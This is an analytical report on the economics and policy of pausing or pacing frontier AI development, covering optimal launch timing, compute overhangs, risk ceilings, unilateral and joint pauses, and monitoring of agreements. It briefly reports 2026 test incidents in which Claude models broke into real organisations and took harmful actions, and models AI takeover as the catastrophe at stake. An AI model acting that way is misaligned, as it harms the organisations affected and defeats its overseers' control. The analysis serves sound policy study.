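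Launching after 7.5 years gives the average person alive today a 74 percent chance of surviving to benefit, compared with 56 percent if the launch comes after 23 years. But the longer delay raises humanity's chance of surviving from 88 to 97 percent.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best wait, counting ordinary deaths | Best wait, counting only extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None (launch at 50% risk) | 118 years (4.8% risk) |
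| 5% | 8.1 years (33%) | 65 years (2.0%) |
| 10% | 9.2 years (20%) | 39 years (1.0%) |
| 20% | 7.5 years (11%) | 23 years (0.5%) |
| 50% | 4.7 years (4.8%) | 11 years (0.2%) |

Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5 percent probably makes the wait too short, even if only people now alive count. About 0.8 percent of the world's population currently dies each year. Bostrom's figure is higher because it spreads everyone's eventual death evenly over time, whereas most people alive today are unlikely to die in the next decade. At 0.8 percent, the best wait in the main example is 13 years and the launch risk is under 4 percent. The death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, so the best wait is between 7.5 and 13 years.

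The rule also treats a failed launch as no worse than dying beforehand. In the three-option example, catastrophe is worth −2,000 points, far worse than missing the benefits. Suppose that each year of delay at full speed reduces the value of success by 2.5 percent and that the 1 percent risk falls at a rate of 20 percent a year. The best plan is then to wait about three years, until the risk is 0.55 percent. That is worth about 81 points, compared with 79 for launching at once and 74.8 for using the safeguards. Under the simple rule, the choice would be to launch at once, because 1 percent is well below 11 percent.

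### Bostrom's waiting times

The 97 percent cutoff came from Bostrom's comparison of launching now with never launching. His timing models also assume a 1,400-year life expectancy after success, but in them the developer chooses when to launch. The table shows his results for an initial risk of 50 percent. Each column adds an assumption to those in the previous column, and the last column shows the launch risk under all of them.

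| Yearly fall in risk | Years of life only | With 3% discounting | Life also twice as good | Extra years also worth less | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Now | Never | Now | Now | 50% |
| 0.1% | Now | 142 years | Now | 1.9 years | 49.9% |
| 1% | Now | 29 years | Now | 4.4 years | 47.9% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 20.6% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years | 4.2% |
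| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.3% |

In the first column, the wait is longest when safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast. If research hardly lowers the risk, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, and if research lowers it very quickly, the work is soon done. A low initial risk is also a reason to launch early. When that risk is 5 percent, an immediate launch is best in Bostrom's first model, even if the risk would fall by 10 percent a year.

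Discounting makes people more patient because it reduces the value of the extra years a successful launch would bring. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, 1,400 expected years after a successful launch are worth only about 33 years today, while the 40 years that people already expect are worth about 18. A 50 percent chance of 33 years is worth less than 18, so someone who expects no safety progress should never launch at those odds. If life after the launch is twice as good, the 1,400 years are worth about 65, and launching becomes worthwhile again.

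Larger benefits have a limited effect on the timing, however. Suppose the risk falls by 10 percent a year and people discount the future at 3 percent. Bostrom's formula then recommends waiting whenever the risk is above about 34 percent, even if success would be infinitely good. Anyone who survives until next year can still get the benefits, and the chance of success will be higher. This is a useful reply to anyone who argues that the benefits of AI are too large to wait for, because even benefits large enough to justify a risk don't justify taking it before finishing safety work that needs only a short delay.

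Bostrom's assumption that each extra year of life is worth less than the one before also lengthens the wait, from 6.7 to 8.4 years when the risk falls by 10 percent a year. After 8.4 years, the launch risk is still about one in five, which few people would call cautious.

These dates are also less precise than they look, because launching somewhat before or after the best date changes life expectancy only slightly. A commenter on Bostrom's paper suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the first model, with the risk falling by 10 percent a year, that sacrifice extends the wait from 9.4 to nearly 20 years and lowers the launch risk from 19 to 6 percent. The concern for humanity's future that Häggström found missing therefore has a large effect on the best date, although it barely moved the 97 percent cutoff.

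### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may not progress at a constant rate. Before anyone has built a superintelligent system, researchers can study only weaker ones. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at this point, followed by diminishing returns. One of his scenarios has these stages:

| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk |
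|---|---|---|
| Before the system exists | 5 years | 5% |
| First months with the system | 0.3 years | 70% |
| The following year | 1 year | 25% |
| The next five years | 5 years | 5% |
| After that | No limit | 2% |

If the initial risk is 50 percent, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once the system exists and launch as soon as the fast progress ends, when the risk has fallen to about 20 percent. If the developer could skip the first five years, it should do so and still pause for 1.3 years. It would then launch five years earlier, at a risk of about 26 percent. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice doesn't apply if the initial risk is 80 percent instead, because the best launch date is then about seven years away whether or not the developer can hurry.

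The advice depends heavily on the windfall. In this scenario, 1.3 years with the finished system removes almost half the risk, and the same reduction would take 12 or 13 years of research at the earlier rate. Bostrom gives sensible reasons to expect some windfall but no data on its size. Without a windfall, a year of research would remove the same amount of risk before or after the system exists, so there would be no special reason to save the pause for the end.

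The 1.3-year pause also depends on counting only people alive today. With the same stages, someone who cared only about preventing extinction and put the background hazard at 0.1 percent a year would pause for about 66 years. Most of the fast progress would still come early, but waiting would be worthwhile even if the risk fell by only 2 percent a year, until it was below 5 percent.

Another assumption is that a developer can hold and study a dangerous system without extra risk. The 2026 incidents, in which Claude models broke into real organisations during tests, cast doubt on this. A more capable system might do serious harm in the same way, or someone might steal it during the pause. Bostrom allows for some added danger by doubling the background death rate once the system exists. If the system already exists and the initial risk is 20 percent, the doubling cuts the best pause from 1.3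 years to about seven months. But he assumes that the added danger comes from the outside world and that launching the system would end it. If the danger comes from the system itself, the better response may be to build it later.

A 1.3-year pause also has to be possible. Bostrom finds a pause most attractive when the leading developer voluntarily uses up its lead, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He estimates that any current lead is only a few months.

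### Medical progress without superintelligence

Much of the pressure to launch early comes from the assumption that nothing else will save people from ageing. Bostrom drops this assumption and supposes that other medical advances cut the death rate to its post-launch level as soon as the system exists. If the system already exists and the initial risk is 50 percent, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. Lowering the discount rate from 3 percent to 1.5 percent extends it to nearly 15 years.

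The delay could begin before the medical advance arrived, as long as people could see the advance coming. In Bostrom's example, we become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting just under ten years does now, because the last 45 years would add only as much risk as 4.5 years do today.

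Bostrom thinks a quick fall in deaths is unlikely because new treatments need long trials and then time to reach most of the world. This is reasonable for the next few years but less convincing for delays that last decades, as some of his do. He also doesn't estimate how likely a medical breakthrough is. A fuller analysis would give it a probability at each date, as he does for different levels of launch risk in his model with safety tests. The omission matters because weaker AI systems could speed up medical research without anyone launching a superintelligent one. Funding medical research would also make a long delay less harmful.

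### Can faster progress lower the total risk?

So far the background hazard has been a fixed number, but technology affects it. Researchers distinguish state hazard, which builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, from step hazard, which comes from each new advance. Living with nuclear weapons is a state hazard, and switching on the first superintelligent system would be a step hazard. For AI more generally, state hazard builds up for as long as a given model is in use, and each move to a stronger model adds step hazard.

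If state hazard is the main danger, slowing down can be a mistake. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a world whose yearly hazard depends only on its level of technology, so its total risk depends on the hazard at each level and the time it spends there. Suppose the world has to pass through a stage with a hazard of 1 percent a year before it becomes safe. If the stage lasts 50 years, the chance of catastrophe is 39 percent. If the world moves twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the chance falls to 22 percent.

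If later technology never becomes safe, catastrophe is eventually certain no matter how fast technology advances. It is also eventually certain if development stops permanently at a dangerous level, even if the yearly risk is low. At a risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 700 years.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also explain why the hazard might eventually fall. As in Jones's models, people value survival more relative to consumption as they get richer, so they become willing to give up a larger share of what they could consume. The hazard first rises with technology and then falls as spending on safety catches up. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have found that pollution follows a similar path in theory. In the model, A is the most that people could consume and x is the share that they do consume. The hazard is

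δ = constant × A^α × x^β

The risk falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving forever only if β is greater than α and the coefficient of risk aversion, γ, is above 1. With the values used in the simulation (α = 1, β = 2, γ = 1.5 and growth of 2 percent a year), consumption eventually grows by only 0.8 percent a year because most of the growth goes to safety. This argument for faster technology therefore depends on society giving up a growing share of the consumption that technology makes possible.

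The gain from speed in that simulation is also small. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's hazard at about 0.1 percent a year, to match a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern, which gives humanity about a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. The jump avoids about 1.1 percentage points of risk, so it would do more harm than good if it created a new step hazard larger than that. Many estimates of the risk from AI are several times that size. A ten-year delay that cut a 5 percent risk to 3 percent would therefore be worthwhile even on these figures.

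The result for step hazard is less clear. If every advance carries the same risk whatever its date, faster progress brings the risks sooner but doesn't change their total. If instead the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ, doubling the speed makes the hazard 2^ζ times as high for half as long, which multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ − 1). The total rises by 41 percent if ζ is 1.5 and falls by 29 percent if ζ is 0.5. For AI, ζ is probably above 1 if safety research needs calendar time, which faster progress would reduce.

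Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that, with good policy, speed can reduce the total even when ζ is much higher, up to 5 with the numbers above. This result relies on safety measures that protect against many dangers at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works equally well no matter how many biology experiments are under way, but every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. AI safety includes both kinds of work. A better method of detecting deception could help every developer, but each new model still needs its own tests.

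Their argument is about accelerating all technology together, and they note that speeding up only dangerous technologies can lower the chance of survival. They also say it is no argument against regulation, since regulation is one of the main ways growth makes the world safer in their model. A commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, which discusses an earlier draft, adds that countries may build dangerous weapons for fear of being conquered, however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* finds the opposite relationship between growth and risk in a scenario where nobody works to reduce the danger.

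Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This is a good reason to reject permanent stagnation, but it is weak evidence about whether to delay one technology temporarily, since medicine, clean energy and most other research could continue during the delay.

### When a pause ends

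A pause may also delay AI by less time than it lasts. If developers stop training larger models but keep buying chips and improving algorithms, they build up unused capability (a "compute overhang") that they can turn into a much stronger model once the pause ends.

Suppose effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, with algorithms improving threefold and computing power growing a little over threefold. After a two-year pause that affected only training runs, developers could increase effective compute 100-fold at once. If the pause also stopped research on algorithms, the jump would be about 11-fold. If it stopped the growth in computing power too, there would be no jump. Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train larger models, so 100-fold is an upper limit.

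With a full overhang, a system that would have arrived three years from now still arrives on time. The pause delays only the models that would have appeared while it lasted. Researchers would have studied those models to prepare for later ones, so the world could face the same system on the same date with less experience. A sudden 100-fold increase would also far exceed the 12.5-fold safety margin calculated earlier and skip three rounds of tests at fourfold intervals.

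This objection applies to pauses that end all at once. Regulators could instead raise the limit in steps, for example by allowing a fourfold increase every three months if the tests go well. Developers would then need about ten months to use up a 100-fold overhang. This schedule would preserve most of the pause's benefit, but the limits would be harder to enforce than the pause itself, because developers would already own the chips.

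### How quickly does safety research reduce risk?

All of these models depend on r, which nobody has measured, so Bostrom uses a range of rates from zero to 99 percent a year. Jones and Gan's effectiveness figures are also assumptions.

In Anthropic's simulation of its worst 2026 incident, newer models took fewer harmful actions than Claude Mythos 5, which is evidence that particular faults can become less common quickly. But there is little reason to think the risk of catastrophe falls in proportion. Anthropic itself was cautious about the result, and fixing a known fault may do nothing about unknown ones. Surveys are no better as a measure of progress, because they have asked different groups about different outcomes.

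Capability also grows while safety research continues. If research would make a given system 20 percent safer each year, but the system developers want to launch becomes 15 percent more dangerous each year, the launch risk falls by only about 5 percent a year. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best wait for people who count ordinary deaths is still about eight years, but they launch at a risk of 33 percent instead of 11 percent. For people who count only extinction, the best wait grows from 23 to 65 years. Slowing capability growth can therefore shorten the delay before a safe launch, if safety research keeps its pace.

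A decision-maker may not need a precise estimate, because the rule also gives the smallest rate of progress that justifies waiting, m × (1 − P)/P. If the launch risk is 5 percent and the only danger in waiting is a 0.1 percent annual chance of extinction, another year is worthwhile if research reduces the launch risk at a rate of at least 1.9 percent a year. The required rate rises to about 15 percent if the danger in waiting is the current death rate of about 0.8 percent a year, and to about 48 percent with Bostrom's 2.5 percent. The evidence can't rule out any of these rates, but 1.9 percent is much easier to achieve than 48 percent.

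## What can limits on AI development guarantee when rivals continue?

If a country delays AI development on its own, a rival may use the time to overtake it. In 2026 this became a central problem in the debate about pacing, which means deliberately delaying when developers build AI above a given capability.

### Who wants to slow down

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They took no position on whether it was time to slow down, so people with very different views of the danger could sign.

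Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said developers may have to pace themselves to give society time to prepare. The Trump administration has largely resisted binding rules. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes its objection: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

In September, Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan starts with independent evaluators working inside each company, a step Anthropic has already accepted. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common limits, and their governments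 would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to help develop its successors. He prefers this to a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable."

Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he estimates that the waiting period would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The same modelling suggests that a six-week delay to one large training run, like the one Anthropic announced in November, would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The US lead over China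 is much shorter than that, so he wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the two governments negotiate.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international ban. For someone who shares that view, a halt is the best option under almost every decision rule.

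Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that speed is the main problem. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organisational change will do more to determine how fast its effects arrive. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence. Resilience has an advantage over pacing because it doesn't need a rival's consent. But much of it is self-insurance, which limits the damage from a disaster and does little against extinction.

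In August, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and five co-authors published *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog. They see good evidence of rapid progress towards AI that does all of its own research and development. They are less sure how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be, and they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing AI development outweigh the drawbacks. They still favour preparing for pacing, partly because a public backlash could otherwise produce crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

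### Four options for regulators

Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, gives one of the more specific answers, listing four options for the American government.

| Option | Example | What auditors must check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves customers | That none of it goes to improving models |
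| Minimum shares | At least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research | How each company uses its computing power |
| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Which models help with research |
| Risk ceiling | At most a 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself |

The pause is a stopgap that the government could impose with almost no preparation. The minimum shares would let companies keep earning money but leave only 5 percent of their computing power for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would then pay the full cost of improvements that its competitors could also use.

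A rule about older models has the most effect if AI is speeding up its own development. Otherwise the rule changes little, so people who doubt that such a speed-up will happen might accept it.

The risk ceiling gives companies the most freedom. A company could meet it by using a safer but less efficient design, for example, and carry on developing. But a risk of 1 percent a month is, per hour, about 14,000 times the limit that regulators set for catastrophic failures in airliners. If three companies each ran that risk, the chance of catastrophe would be about 42 percent over 18 months of development. If pacing added a year, it would rise to about 60 percent. To keep the total over those 30 months to around 40 percent, as the AI Futures Project hopes to do, each company would have to average less than 0.6 percent a month.

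In August the AI Futures Project called a well-run risk ceiling its best guess at the ideal system, but by November it had doubts about using one soon. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to make judgements without a principled basis, under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, a comparison that also supports leaving a safety margin.

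The project now prefers to limit computing power directly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable.

### Can a regulator limit both danger and delay?

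A risk ceiling alone doesn't limit how long development takes, and a government that fears a rival also wants a limit on delay. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan works out the conditions under which a regulator can guarantee both.

His example starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control. The ceiling is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. No stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped.

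Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces the danger from every later model:

hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

Adding about 0.69 to S halves both hazards. Without safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, which makes catastrophe about 94 percent likely within a month. That is 57 times the combined ceiling of 0.0492, so the companies need

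S = ln(2.82/0.0492) ≈ 4.05

If all computing power goes to safety research, S grows by at most 0.236 a month at the productivity Gan assumes, so it takes at least 17.2 months to reach 4.05. The companies have 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2/30), no rule can meet both promises.

Gan also finds a policy that works whenever productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed level. For 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and does not make its models more capable. Its computing power quadruples in that time. The company then follows the original full-speed development schedule exactly one year late, using an eighth of its computing power instead of the half it would have needed a year earlier, and puts the rest into safety.

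| Lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out | Can it promise both limits? | Risk of catastrophe | Loss of services over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | – | – |
| 0.69 | Yes, with 12 months of safety research first | 8% | 13% |
| 1 | Yes, with 7.5 months of safety research first | 8% | 4.1% |

The 13 percent figure makes the policy look easier than it would be. Customers would receive nothing for the entire 30 months, and few companies could survive that long without revenue. The five-year loss is small only because services grow so quickly that most of their value comes later. The version in the last row serves customers again after 7.5 months, so better evidence about safety research that ruled out the lower productivities would reduce customers' loss by about two thirds.

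That evidence doesn't exist yet. Gan bases his figure for the productivity of safety research on the AI Futures Project's guess that risk ceilings could cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. He treats that drop as the effect of a 12-month pause. To fit the guess, safety research has to remove 8.3 percent of all later danger each month, or about 64 percent a year, using only 5 percent of a company's computing power. Gan calls the sizes of his results "judgments, not estimates".

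This judgement looks optimistic. Even at 0.57 times the assumed productivity, the same small share of computing power would remove about 45 percent of the danger each year. If it removed only 20 percent a year, the rate in the earlier example of waiting times, productivity would be about a fifth of Gan's figure, and companies would need more than six years to get below the ceiling.

The 75 percent risk at full speed, by contrast, may be too pessimistic. If it were 5 percent, the common survey figure, and the ceiling stayed the same, the final model's danger would have to fall by only a little over half, and the minimum productivity would drop from 0.57 to about 0.11. Gan keeps the minimum at 0.57 for lower risks because he tightens the ceiling in proportion. The regulator never has to compare the value of AI with the harm from a catastrophe, but whether the two promises are compatible still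 depends on the same disputed probabilities as every other rule.

Relaxing the deadline lowers the minimum productivity more than relaxing the ceiling does. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, allowing 24 months of delay lowers it to about 0.41, while doubling the ceiling lowers it only to about 0.47. Complying with the ceiling also doesn't guarantee low total risk. A company that stayed exactly at the limit for 30 months would comply, yet the total risk from all three companies could reach 77 percent, slightly more than at full speed. Under the policy in the table, the total risk is only 8 percent because the policy's monthly danger is well below the ceiling most of the time. Gan points out that a limit on the total danger would control the risk directly.

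### When slowing down raises the risk

If safety research is weaker than assumed, a risk ceiling still limits the danger but delays development for longer. Gan's ceiling delays development by 25 months if research is half as productive as assumed, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Minimum shares of computing power fix the development dates, so weak research increases the danger instead.

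In the extreme case where safety research achieves nothing, slowing development raises the risk of catastrophe. Gan sets the shares at 25 percent for safety research and 7.7 percent for capability research, which stretches development from 18 months to 30. The probability of catastrophe then rises by 5.4 points, from 75 to about 80 percent, because each advance is as dangerous as before but people live with each dangerous model for longer. A rule that limits AI research to older models raises the probability by 16.8 points, because most of its delay comes near the end, when models are most dangerous.

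In this case, moving computing power from customers to safety research without slowing development would waste that computing power and leave the risk unchanged, but do no other harm. In his companion paper on where the computing power for safety should come from, Gan finds that, for the same loss to customers, this approach comes within one percentage point of the best rule he tested that also slows capability research.

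The 5.4-point increase is a good reason to find out whether safety research works, but a weak argument against minimum shares. Gan also compares the rules under ten descriptions of how safety research might work. Minimum shares lower the risk under all ten, by between 15 and 71 points. The risk ceiling's effect ranges from a 74-point reduction to a 24-point increase.

The AI Futures Project also objects that fixed shares provide most of the extra time early, while models are still fairly weak. It would rather have that time later, when more capable AI can help with safety research. Bostrom similarly advised saving a pause for the end. In Gan's example, however, a 12-month pause for safety research works best at the start, where it cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Knowledge gained early reduces the risk from every later model, and pausing while models are weak is not very dangerous.

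Gan then favours waiting by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and that half of the early knowledge is lost as models improve. The best time to pause moves to the tenth month, but pausing then leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for pausing at the start. Under these assumptions, pausing too early does little harm, far less than a planned pause that never happens would do.

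### Slowing down alone

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan adds a rival country that starts six months behind. At first, the rival makes 81 percent of its progress by copying the leader. If the leader stops, the rival needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because it has less and less left to copy. The rival's safety research adds knowledge half as quickly as the leader's.

The table gives the risk of a catastrophe in either country if the leader follows a rule and the rival doesn't. The middle column shows the risk if all danger ends when the first country finishes development, perhaps because its AI can defend against the other's. The last column shows the risk if the danger continues until both have finished.

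| What the leader does | Risk if danger ends with the first to finish | Risk if danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months, with more safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Limits capability research to 5% and gives safety 25% | 41% | 86% |
| Moves 25% of computing power from customers to safety | 57% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for research | 87% | 97% |
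| Keeps to a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

When Gan leaves the rival out, the risk ceiling lowers the danger from the leader's own systems from 75 to 65 percent. When he includes the rival, the ceiling raises the total risk from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end, so the rival almost catches up and both countries run extremely dangerous systems for longer. A regulator who tested the rule only on domestic companies would wrongly conclude that it reduces risk.

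This result depends on the leader keeping its limit whatever happens. The AI Futures Project would relax the limit if China sped up and tighten it if China adopted similar limits. It also hopes China might follow voluntarily. An adjustable limit should therefore do better than the fixed one in the table, but only if the government can see what its rival is doing.

The assumption about when danger ends matters even more. A unilateral pause leaves a risk of 29 percent if the first country to finish can protect everyone, and 94 percent if it can't, because the rival then completes its own dangerous development however careful the leader has been. The 29 percent figure therefore relies on a forecast of what the winner could do, as well as of what the pause would achieve.

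A leader can lengthen its lead by making its work harder to steal or copy. Halving the rate of copying would let it pause for about 15 months instead of 12, which would lower the risk from 29 percent to 18, again assuming that the danger ends once the first developer finishes. The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown combined with much better security could increase the American lead, since racing ahead with poor security may give China the results.

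Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. In Gan's model, that advantage is smaller than it sounds. The rival in his model does its own research so slowly that the leader could match it with about a sixtieth (1.7 percent) of the leader's computing power. A rival with a ninth of the leader's computing power, and correspondingly less reliance on copying, would catch up in roughly eight or nine months instead of 12. That is enough time for a useful pause, but not for one lasting years.

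### Why a joint pause can do more

Almost all the benefit of an agreement to pause comes from the extra time it allows. With a 12-month pause, the risk is 29 percent if only the leading country pauses and 27 percent if both countries do. The leader can't pause alone for longer than 12 months without falling behind, but two countries that pause together can continue, which lowers the risk to 7 percent after 24 months and 2.3 percent after 36.

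The risk falls so steeply because safety research compounds in Gan's model. A company that moves its computing power from capability research to safety research removes about 89 percent of its later danger in 12 months and more than 99.8 percent in 36. At half the assumed productivity, 36 months would remove about 96 percent. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If it lasts until both finish, a joint pause of 24 months leaves a risk of 79 percent rather than 7 percent. An agreement would then have to cover how the rival develops AI after the pause, including its safety research.

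Joint pauses become harder to maintain as they go on. Companies keep adding computing power, so a country that secretly resumed development could make faster progress than at the start. The rival would need 12 months to catch the paused leader if it cheated on the first day, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year and 5.7 months if it cheated after two. The leader would have less time to respond, even though the visible gap between the countries had not changed.

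Gan works out how much monitoring would make cheating a bad bet. He gives each country 2.5 points if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1 if the two end up racing, which is what happens when the cheat is caught in time. If q is the chance of being caught, keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

2.5 ≥ q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3.2

which means that q must be at least 32 percent. As the time to respond gets shorter, inspectors have to work harder to maintain that chance. Eventually the monitoring costs a country more than the 1.5 points it gains from the agreement. With Gan's numbers, this happens after 18.9 months.

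The 2.3 percent risk therefore assumes a pause about twice as long as these countries would have reason to keep. Gan suggests ways to extend the time they would comply. If both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research, the agreement holds for 25.5 months. If monitoring costs half as much, it holds until month 31.8, by which time a country that cheated could no longer catch up before the scheduled end. If monitoring costs twice as much, neither country has reason to join. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement with China, includes a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, so it would need much better terms than Gan's basic example.

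The values of 2.5, 3.2 and 1 are invented, and Gan says no evidence guides them. A 32 percent chance of detection may be too little for a government to rely on, because a country that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three. If a race would end in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, as in Gan's own simulation, a country that caught its rival cheating might prefer to stay paused. Its threat to restart therefore isn't believable until six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

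### What verification would require

Inspectors can't check whether companies keep their promises unless they know how the companies use their computing power. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every form of pacing short of switching off the chips depends on knowing this. For instance, a company could appear to follow a rule about older models while breaking it on chips that nobody monitors. He proposes regular reports on how much computing power goes to customers, safety research and capability research, with independent auditors to check them.

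Within one country, auditors with the same access as employees could probably do most of this checking, helped by whistleblowers and heavy penalties. Checking another government is much harder because it can hide data centres, tamper with equipment or refuse entry. Fist and colleagues describe several methods that might work without exposing secrets, such as chips that report what kind of program they are running and power meters that show how a data centre is being used. None is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on them. Fist and colleagues warn that without better methods, pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing", since it is easier to check that chips are off than what they are doing.

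These methods look worth funding even to people who don't want to slow down yet. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring does more for the agreement than matching safety research. Better monitoring also keeps both a pause and a launch possible.

### What the pending bills would add

Some members of Congress want binding rules. In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, endorsed the employees' statement within a week and called for mandatory rules. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would require developers to report to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fist and colleagues support such reporting because the companies have most of the evidence about AI that does AI research. The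 reports could also help narrow the range of plausible productivities in Gan's calculation.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two other proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by 4 December. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement would do less to address the danger from models used inside a company, which is where Gan's calculation starts.

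The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to pacing. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. An American regulator with those powers could enforce minimum shares or a ceiling at home, and would have something to offer China in return for similar inspections. But most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, as long as the period of full-speed development in the AI Futures Project's example.
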